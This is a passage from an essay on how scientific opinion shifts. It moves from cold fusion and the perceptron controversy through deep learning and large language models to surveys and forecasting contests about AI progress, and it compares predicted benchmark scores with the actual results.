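Physicists could check the claim that evening with a short calculation. Two deuterium nuclei release about 3.7 million electronvolts on average when they fuse, and about half of these fusions emit a neutron. Producing one watt of heat would therefore take about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would emit nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone standing nearby within hours. The two chemists were unharmed, and the neutron rate they reported was many millions of times too low to account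 for the heat they claimed.

Laboratories around the world tried the experiment anyway, since it needed little more than a battery, a jar and some palladium. Within three weeks a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat, and another at Georgia Tech reported neutrons and then withdrew the claim because its detector was responding to warmth. In early May Nathan Lewis of the California Institute of Technology told the American Physical Society that his group had found no fusion and explained how errors in measuring heat could produce the Utah result. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive and advised against a special programme. A small group of believers has kept working on cold fusion. In 2019 a team that Google had funded for several years reported in *Nature* that it had found no evidence of the effect.

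Polanyi would say that hundreds of scientists wasted their time on polywater and cold fusion, and in a sense they did. But chemists and physicists settled both episodes by repeating the experiments and finding the errors, not by disbelieving the claims, and the people who joined quickly also left quickly. The work on polywater lasted a few years, and most of those who tried cold fusion stopped within a year. Scientists took much longer to accept prions, and longer still to accept continental drift.

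Four famous episodes can't show how often surprising claims turn out to be true, so they can't prove that openness is generally beneficial. They do suggest that how long a field takes to judge a surprising claim depends heavily on how long one good test takes. A cold fusion experiment took days or weeks. A prion experiment in animals took months, and the decisive test of drift wasn't possible until ships and magnetometers were available. Resistance protects a field most when tests are slow or when people, such as doctors, might act on a false claim before anyone can check it. When tests are quick and cheap, scientists can take up a false claim and drop it before it does much harm. Some claims about AI are quick to check, since anyone with an account can rerun a test on a public model in an afternoon. But a claim about an unreleased model can be as hard for outsiders to check as Prusiner's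 was in 1982.

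## How machine learning has changed its mind before

Machine learning researchers have changed their preferred method several times, and more than once they have returned to one they had dismissed. They retreated from neural networks around 1970 and came back to them in the 1980s. Language researchers turned from hand-written rules to statistics in the 1990s. Deep learning took over after 2012, and large language models followed. Each change came from existing researchers switching methods, newcomers arriving with the new one, or both, and the records give some idea of how much each contributed.

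### The retreat from neural networks

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and fires if the total is high enough. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, made the best-known early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, fires when

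w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ their weights, and θ the threshold.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a mathematical study of what perceptrons cannot do. Both worked in symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which programmers write facts and rules for a machine to reason with. The study's best-known example is "exclusive or", for which the unit should fire when exactly one input is on. No weights can achieve this. The unit must stay silent when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so each weight is larger than θ. The two weights together are then larger than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

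Adding a layer lets the network compute exclusive or. One extra unit detects that both inputs are on, and the output unit subtracts twice that signal from x₁ + x₂ and fires if the result is above one half. Researchers on both sides knew this, but nobody had a good way to train the weights in the extra layer. Minsky and Papert judged that work on larger versions would be "sterile". Their proof was conclusive evidence that a single layer can't compute exclusive or, but much weaker evidence that all neural networks were a dead end.

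Many people nevertheless took the proof to have settled the larger question. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how that happened. According to the official history, Minsky and Papert showed that progress on neural networks was impossible, and researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this account became official because symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authorities. Specialists could interpret the arguments in several ways. He adds that researchers rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

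The retreat seems to have happened mostly because few new researchers entered the field. Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, estimate that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide still worked on neural networks in the early 1970s, and suggest that critics may have dissuaded others from joining them. They were the sort of minority Kitcher recommends, because they kept a doubtful method alive until someone could test it properly.

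### The revival of the 1980s

By the end of the 1980s the few hundred researchers had become several thousand. Rappa and Debackere attribute the growth to better computers for simulating networks, progress in neurobiology and the move to networks with several layers. They also credit a group of researchers, led by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who promoted the idea of many simple units working in parallel. The missing method for training networks with several layers was back-propagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each earlier weight contributed to it. Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

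In February 1990, Rappa and Debackere sent questionnaires to 2,037 neural network researchers in 35 countries, whom they had found through publications from 1988 and 1989. They received 720 replies. They classed the quarter who entered the field earliest as pioneers. The table covers the 377 respondents at universities whose status on entry was clear.

| | Pioneers (95) | Later entrants (282) |
|---|---|---|
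| Were students when they entered | nearly 70% | about 54% |
| Average age on entry, students | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Average age on entry, graduates | 34.3 | 37.0 |
| Average professional experience on entry, graduates | 8.1 years | 8.8 years |

Researchers in the field were young, especially at the start. But about 46% of the later entrants, some 130 people, had finished their training and had typically worked for almost nine years before they took up neural networks. Whether they count as converts depends on how one defines the community. The revival drew on several disciplines, and some of its leaders were psychologists and physicists who changed subject in mid-career but had never belonged to symbolic AI.

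Their reasons for entering differed more by when they entered than by age. Later entrants gave more weight than pioneers to funding, recognition, the successes of others and the opinions of leading researchers. Pioneers cared more about intellectual appeal and expected to stay for more than ten years, while later entrants expected to stay two to five. Students and graduates who entered at the same stage gave similar answers. This fits Messeri's finding about geologists that what matters is whether an idea has become respectable.

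The survey reached only people who were still in the field in 1990. Older pioneers were more likely to have retired by then, so the survey overstates the share of pioneers who began as students. It also misses anyone who tried neural networks and gave up. Some respondents were recalling decisions they had made many years earlier.

Citations offer some evidence on whether members of the symbolic camp changed sides. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic methods, and charted the ratio between cited publications of each kind over time. They describe a long period in which the symbolic camp mocked and ostracized the neural network camp. They also took 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and linked each pair of the 100 most cited authors by how often the same paper cited both.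 These authors fell into two tight clusters.

The two separate clusters suggest that AI changed mainly because one group grew relative to the other. This evidence is indirect, because the map pools all years and can't show individuals moving between the clusters. The two collections also depend on search terms, so a paper that used an artificial neural network to predict river levels would count for one side and a paper about the programming language Lisp for the other, whatever their authors thought about how to build intelligent machines.

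### Statistics in language processing

In the 1980s, most researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, wrote grammars and rules by hand. Twenty years later, most NLP researchers estimated probabilities from large collections of text. Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012) traced this change in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*. They used a program to sort papers from 1980 to 2008 by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, into 73 topics. They then assigned each author to the topics of his or her papers and counted how many authors moved from one topic to another between successive three-year periods.

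They found a sharp break between 1989 and 1994, when the US government ran competitive evaluations. One series, the Message Understanding Conferences, asked teams to extract facts about events from text and enter them in a template, and only those who took part in the test could attend. Another tested systems that answered spoken questions about airline flights. The main sponsor was DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which also held workshops that brought language researchers together with speech recognition researchers, whose field already used statistical methods as standard.

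Anderson and colleagues looked at the 50 most prolific authors who first published in the society's venues in 1989. Half were speech researchers, and 16 of those 25 never published there again after the evaluations ended. The other nine stayed, mostly by moving towards language topics. Meanwhile, people who had worked on the message evaluations took up the probabilistic methods that the speech researchers had brought in, and later moved into tasks such as finding the names of people and places in text.

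Anderson and colleagues also measured how many people stayed in the field from one three-year period to the next:

retention = authors who published in both periods / authors who published in either

Retention jumped when the evaluations began, fell when they ended, though not to its old level, and climbed to its highest values in the 2000s. Growth in the field lowers this measure, although the paper describes it as unaffected by growth. If 100 authors all stay and 100 newcomers join them, retention is 50%. The measure therefore understates the share of authors who stayed, and the true rise may have been larger.

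Publication records can't show whether linguists who started using statistics were persuaded by the methods or were following DARPA's funding. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, and the older ones remembered both pressures. They described a small community that had lived on "patient money", which required no deliverables, and had judged systems by impressive demonstrations. In 1993 the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand, gave researchers a common test. One interviewee said that DARPA began to demand yearly scores after Anthony Tether became its director in 2001. Some regretted the loss of funding for adventurous research, while others thought that numerical scores finally moved the field away from techniques whose main merit was elegance.

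### Deep learning after 2012

Neural networks went out of favour again in the 1990s. Bao and colleagues write that mainstream researchers thought deep networks, which have many layers, needed too much computing and lacked theoretical elegance. Opinion changed with the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer was wrong if the program's five best guesses did not include the correct label. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network from Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

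Most entrants used deep networks the following year. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the competition "a striking showcase" for the method. At least some of the entrants had switched from older techniques. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, led by the established computer vision researcher Andrew Zisserman, entered with them in 2012 and won one of the competition's tasks in 2014 with a deep network. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there was "a lot of stigma" around deep networks. He thinks the community might have taken many more years to accept them without such benchmarks.

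Fewer researchers changed their minds quickly outside the competition. Bao and colleagues studied 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They used a program that compares the meaning of titles and abstracts to score, from 0 to 100, how closely each person's papers in a given year resembled that person's earlier ones. After 2012, a score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but also with a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year.

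The citation penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and largest in 2022. A researcher who kept to the old topics in 2014 would have seen her output stay steady and her citations barely change, so she would have had little evidence from her own career that the field was changing. The penalty was also small. A second analysis, which matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, found a difference of only about one percentile point, too small to distinguish from chance.

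Many of these researchers stayed and changed their work. The number who published at the two conferences in a given year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, but some decline was bound to follow because Bao and colleagues chose people who had published by 2012. Those who left tended to be junior and less productive, and they were no more attached to their old subjects than those who stayed. Most of those who stayed partly changed subjects. In about 60% of the yearly records after 2012, new work scored between 25 and 50 for similarity to the same person's earlier work. Many researchers also adapted by working with new co-authors.

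Institutions also adapted at different speeds. In 2013, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a deep learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Over the next decade, the topics at the two older conferences moved steadily closer to those at ICLR. Bao and colleagues measured this gap in topics, not the yearly share of papers that used deep networks. The conferences grew so much that newcomers must have written most of the deep learning papers, even if nearly every established researcher had switched to deep learning.

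### Large language models

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and the largest can follow plain instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, in November 2022. Gururaja and colleagues began their interviews that month and finished in May 2023. Their interviewees described a cycle they had lived through more than once. An important paper appears, and many others apply its method to every available task, which one interviewee called "picking the low-hanging fruit". When the easy results run out, researchers look for the method's flaws and for alternatives, until another important paper starts the cycle again.

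Experienced researchers disagreed about where the newest models belonged in this cycle. Several thought that making models bigger was a reliable recipe that required more money than thought. A minority thought the latest results were different in kind, because the models had abilities that earlier increases in size had not produced. The same result therefore changed some researchers' views a good deal and others' hardly at all. They differed over whether it was surprising, which is what a likelihood ratio measures.

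Several interviewees thought the field had concentrated on fewer methods than in earlier cycles. One complained that everybody "collapses on this one approach" and abandons the rest. Another described colleagues from linguistics departments who left because the focus on machine learning alienated them. Like the holdouts in Kuhn's account, these researchers are no longer counted when people assess the field's opinion.

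More new researchers entered the field than in any earlier shift. Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 authors in the society's venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, and the number of first-time authors had grown exponentially since the mid-2010s. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) tracked a range of language tasks from 2012 to 2021 and found that researchers changed their approach to a task more often after language models trained in advance on large amounts of text became available. The paper uses "paradigm" much more narrowly than Kuhn did, to mean the general form in which researchers pose a task, such as classifying a text or generating one.

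### What sets the pace

Established researchers in AI have usually changed what they work on within a few years of a landmark result, whereas geologists took forty years to accept moving continents. Shared benchmarks explain much of the difference. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which traces them to DARPA's evaluations, lists four parts of a benchmark:

- a stated prediction problem
- a fixed dataset, split into examples for training and examples for testing
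- a measure of success
- a public table of scores

Rivals who agree on a benchmark have settled in advance what counts as winning, so a researcher who found neural networks ugly could still see from the ImageNet results that they performed best. Kuhn thought supporters of rival paradigms lack such an agreement.

Comparing benchmark scores shows only which method does better on that test. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that reliance on these scores had narrowed the field. Several families of methods faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014, including support vector machines, which separate categories with the widest possible margin, and Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward accuracy, because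 deep networks reliably become more accurate as they grow. When scientists can publish well only by beating the best score, the safest choice is to make small improvements to a proven method.

If they are right, benchmarks speed up agreement partly by removing rival standards of success. They can also speed up agreement on a wrong conclusion. Some of Gururaja's interviewees blamed the neglect of neural networks until 2011 on the demand for immediate good scores, the same demand that later brought the networks back.

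Small gains on a benchmark are weak evidence. *Position* (2026) collects studies showing that whether a method seems better often depends on the choice of test, and that the random numbers used to start training can matter more than the reported gain. Suppose chance moves the measured gap between two methods by a standard deviation of one point, and a truly better method would lead by one point on average. A one-point lead is then e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable if the method is better as it is if the two are equal. Chance on that scale could not produce AlexNet's lead of about eleven points. A field that changes its mind only in response to large gains will therefore often be right to ignore small ones.

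Computing costs limit who can check a result. Hinton's group trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so any well-equipped laboratory could try the method that winter. Training the largest language models takes resources that only a few companies have. Outsiders can test such a model once a company releases it, but they can rarely repeat the training, so they must take claims about why it works largely on trust.

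Publication is also fast in computer science. Papers in conference proceedings count as formal publications, the main conferences meet every year, and authors usually post their papers online before review. Grant committees are slower, and studies reviewed by Bao and colleagues found that these committees mark down novel proposals. When a field is shifting, conferences may therefore reward a researcher for changing her approach while her funder penalises her for it.

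Moving is also costly in itself. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far scientists and inventors move from their earlier work. For papers they compared the journals an author cites now with those the same author cited before:

size of move = 1 − similarity between the two sets of journals

A score of 0 means the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 means no journal appears in both sets. The study covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia's summary. The further people moved from their earlier work, the fewer citations their new work received, and the less likely it was to be among the most cited 5%. The pattern held for scientists who turned to COVID-19, although papers on the pandemic did well in general. It also held across fields, career stages and funding,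 and adapting has been getting harder.

This seems to contradict the deep learning data, in which researchers who moved further from their own past work were cited more, but both results can be true. Hill and colleagues averaged over all of science, mostly in ordinary times, whereas deep learning was a booming field to move into. Bao and colleagues also counted only papers accepted by either of two selective conferences, so a move that ended in rejection would lower a researcher's measured output but would not appear in the citation figures. Researchers who moved did publish less in the data.

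An outside review, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but says the study didn't explore the benefits of moving enough. It suggests that the rewards may come later, and questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure how far researchers move. Even a smaller penalty for moving would discourage researchers from acting on a change of mind, so publication data probably understate how many have changed their minds.

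### What NLP researchers thought their colleagues believed

Most of this evidence concerns what people publish. The best source on what they believe is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). It surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022 and analysed the answers of 327 people who had written at least two papers for Association for Computational Linguistics venues in the previous three years. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each.

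| Statement (abridged) | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | about 48% | 67% |
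| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 49% | 51% |

The community estimated its own split over language understanding almost perfectly but badly misjudged its own views on scaling. The scaling statement covered "practically any important problem", a strong claim that a researcher could reject while still expecting large gains from bigger models, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence.

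The sample covers about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. It has too many Americans (58%, against 35% of the society's members) and probably too many users of Twitter, where 37% of respondents heard about the survey. Academics made up 73% of the sample and were more critical of private firms than industry researchers were. The few respondents who said they were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, against 18.5 for those who were slightly confident.

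People treat their field's opinion as evidence, so misjudging what colleagues believe can distort their own views. A researcher might give even odds to the strong claim about scaling, and think any colleague has a 60% chance of agreeing with it if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Each colleague who agrees then multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each who disagrees divides them by 1.5. If she believes that five of ten colleagues accept the claim, she stays at 50%. If she knew that only two did, her odds would fall to 1.5⁻⁶, or about 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8%. The example exaggerates the effect because colleagues read the same papers, so their opinions are far from independent.

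Knowing the true figure would make her agree more with her field, which helps her only if the field is right. If most of her colleagues are wrong about scaling, misjudging their views keeps her from sharing their mistake. So an accurate picture of opinion can't replace evidence about the models themselves.

It is easier to predict how misjudging colleagues' views affects what researchers say and work on. Michael and colleagues point out that a young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers to dislike it. Others spend effort defending a view most readers already hold, or build arguments on a premise most readers reject. In 2022 many doubters of scaling probably thought about half the field disagreed with them, when fewer than one in five did. Some may have kept quiet to avoid a quarrel, which would have made the mistaken impression harder to correct.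 Many researchers can also privately revise their views after a landmark result but go on talking as before, because each assumes the others have not changed their minds.

ChatGPT appeared about five months after the survey closed. Asking the same people the same questions again would show how many of the 83% who rejected the claim about scaling have since accepted it, and whether they know how many of their colleagues have too.

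## What AI researchers forecast and what happened

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran nearly identical surveys of AI researchers before and after ChatGPT's release, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at everything moved thirteen years earlier.

### Four surveys of conference authors

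Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. She invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. At first these were only the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, but since 2023 the survey has covered six venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group wrote to about 20,000 people in 2023 and roughly 15% replied. It paid respondents, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be more likely than others to answer.

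The survey's main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents consider whether such machines could be built, not whether anyone would use them, and assume that science continues without a major disruption. A separate group answers a similar question about when machines could do every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

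| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and then averaged the curves:

combined chance by year t = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t)

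Here Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to HLMI arriving by year t, and N is the number of people. The dates in the table are the years in which the combined chance reaches 50%, which need not match what a typical respondent thinks. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 30%, the combined chance is 55%, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both depend on judgement calls. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain that even tidying their code and data moved the 2022 survey's date from 2059 to 2060.

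The changes between surveys are more reliable than any single date, because the researchers analyzed each survey the same way. By their measure, HLMI was about 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The forecast date hardly moved during the first six years, which included the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold and the language model GPT-3, and then moved thirteen years earlier in about fifteen months.

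AI Impacts drew a new sample for each survey, so its results cannot directly show how much of the shift came from researchers changing their minds and how much from new researchers joining the field. But a field does not replace most of its members in fifteen months. Although the 2023 survey added four venues, Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues answered much like those from the old ones. Most of the shift must have come from researchers who changed their minds, which Planck's principle would not predict.

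Forecasts for nearer and more specific achievements moved much less. Respondents in both 2022 and 2023 forecast when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. The 2023 forecasts were earlier than the 2022 forecasts for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average date was one year earlier.

AI Impacts had also asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016, however, and by the later surveys the forecast dates for 15 of them had been pushed back. This was partly because the group kept asking about tasks that AI had arguably managed already, and someone who answers in 2023 cannot give a date before 2023. But the 2016 respondents were also too optimistic about physical work. They gave AI even odds of outdoing truck drivers by 2027, whereas respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants. The 2016 group was too pessimistic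 about writing, giving AI even odds of producing a good high-school essay by 2026. Chatbots were writing such essays by the end of 2022.

The wording of a question can change forecasts more than a year of news does. Half of the respondents named the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. In 2023 the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group within 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives more accurate answers, so they weight both equally. The last two columns of the table show a stranger gap. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every job about seventy years after they can do every task, though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents may have read "occupation" as including physical work or actual adoption, despite the instructions.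 Whatever the reason, many researchers do not seem to have a settled date in mind.

AI researchers also don't seem to notice how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot", although their forecasts ranged over many decades. NLP researchers had misjudged their colleagues in a similar way.

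Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear AI will cause human extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI. If others declined for the same reason, the sample has too few people who think HLMI is impossible or very remote. That would make the forecast dates too early, but it would not explain a shift of thirteen years unless many more of them declined in 2023 than in 2022.

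AI Impacts did not post the results of the December 2024 survey until September 2026. By then, AI had already beaten at least one of the survey's forecasts by solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which the median forecast of the more than 1,000 respondents had put at about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

Other surveys ask researchers what they want rather than what they expect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could hold that view because they expect rapid progress, or because they expect slow progress and think the companies are careless.

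### The same people, asked again

In late 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues again contacted people who had answered the 2016 survey. They had changed many questions for new respondents, but returning respondents got exactly the questions they had answered in 2016, according to a team member's comment on *2022 AI expert survey results*. The returning group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, which turned out to be the wrong direction. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, so the safest reading is that three years of progress had not made these researchers expect HLMI any sooner.

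Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has roughly every month asked the same AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists for forecasts. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have forecast accurately in tournaments, and to members of the public.

In its first round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as farming. Panellists assigned a probability to each level, then answered again nine months later, in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the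 average expected level for people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of 0.20 is substantial because each level on the scale is a large step. The expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability, so an expert who moved 20 percentage points of probability from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" would raise it by 0.20. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed half of the gap between the two groups. The public fell further behind both groups.

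Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level, despite nine months of rapid AI progress. Some of those who lowered their forecasts may have had reasons, but the question is vague enough that people may just interpret it differently on different days. If so, some of the increases are noise too, and the average change is a better guide than any individual's.

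In the same round, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an affordable commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median date of 2047. These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so if we take the expert medians at face value, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (80% × 50%).

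This milestone looks easier than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, but LEAP's experts forecast a later date for it than respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey forecast for HLMI. The two surveys differ in participants, wording and method, so comparing their dates reveals little and does not show that experts have lengthened their timelines.

Averages also hide how much LEAP's experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to the uncertainty that each expert expressed and about half to disagreement between experts. For example, the most optimistic quarter of the panel expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

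### A share of votes or a probability

One of LEAP's first results started a dispute that shows how a forecast can change meaning as it reaches the public. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

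The institute had asked panellists what percentage of LEAP's own panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A critic compared this with an election. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might give her a 90% chance of winning, so reporting 55% as her chance of winning would be badly wrong. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% for the rapid scenario even though she thinks it has no chance of happening. A colleague who thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would agree on it, and no chance of rapid progress otherwise, might also answer 23%.

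The institute asked experts to predict what other people would say because those predictions can be checked in 2030 and the best forecasters rewarded, whereas nobody could directly settle whether progress was "rapid". One of the researchers defended reading the answers as the probability that reality will best match each scenario. After more criticism, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. By then others had repeated the original wording, and Wladawsky-Berger's summary still gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

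The critic also objected that the scenarios left no option for someone who expected less progress than the slow one describes. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes. The institute replied that such a person could choose the slow scenario as the nearest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it. Two experts who choose the same scenario may therefore disagree about what AI can do today, as well as about what it will do by 2030.

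### Forecasts with a score

Forecasts of test scores can be checked within a year or two. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged one of the first contests for such forecasts. In August 2021, forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best score AI would reach on several tests by the end of June 2022. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The forecasters expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the best scores were 50% and 68%.

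Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50% on MATH, in the last two days of the contest. Until then the best published score was about 7%, so a week earlier the forecast would have looked too high. The forecasters also overestimated progress on a third test, which measured whether image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

The same summer, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some questions were about AI benchmarks, including MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. In 2025 the institute calculated the probability each group had given to AI systems scoring as high as they did.

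| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9% | 21% |
| MMLU | 7% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20% | 44% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups underestimated progress on all three tests, but the experts gave the true outcomes two to three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. These errors were not fully independent, because all three results came from the same few years of larger language models. The participants overestimated progress in cheap hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

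People who followed AI closely made better forecasts in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers of 421 people whom the newsletter AI Digest recruited around the start of that year. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
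|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
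| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, although FrontierMath was easier to forecast than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so many respondents only had to forecast the remaining increase. The forecasts were least accurate on revenue and public opinion. Forecasters extrapolated revenue growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. Epoch AI suggests this is because good data on these topics was scarcer.

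People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher scores than the others but were no more accurate overall, so a year of results did little to show whose timelines were better. This is partly because people can expect the same scores but disagree about how much they matter. For example, some think benchmarks leave out the hard parts of real work.

Most forecasts made later in 2025 proved too low. In November and December, LEAP's median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems in the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed, solving five of the 15 problems. No earlier model had solved more than one, but together they had solved three, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so AI had improved less than the jump from 7% to 33% implies. But Todd puts the best score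 at the end of 2025 at 53%, or about eight problems.

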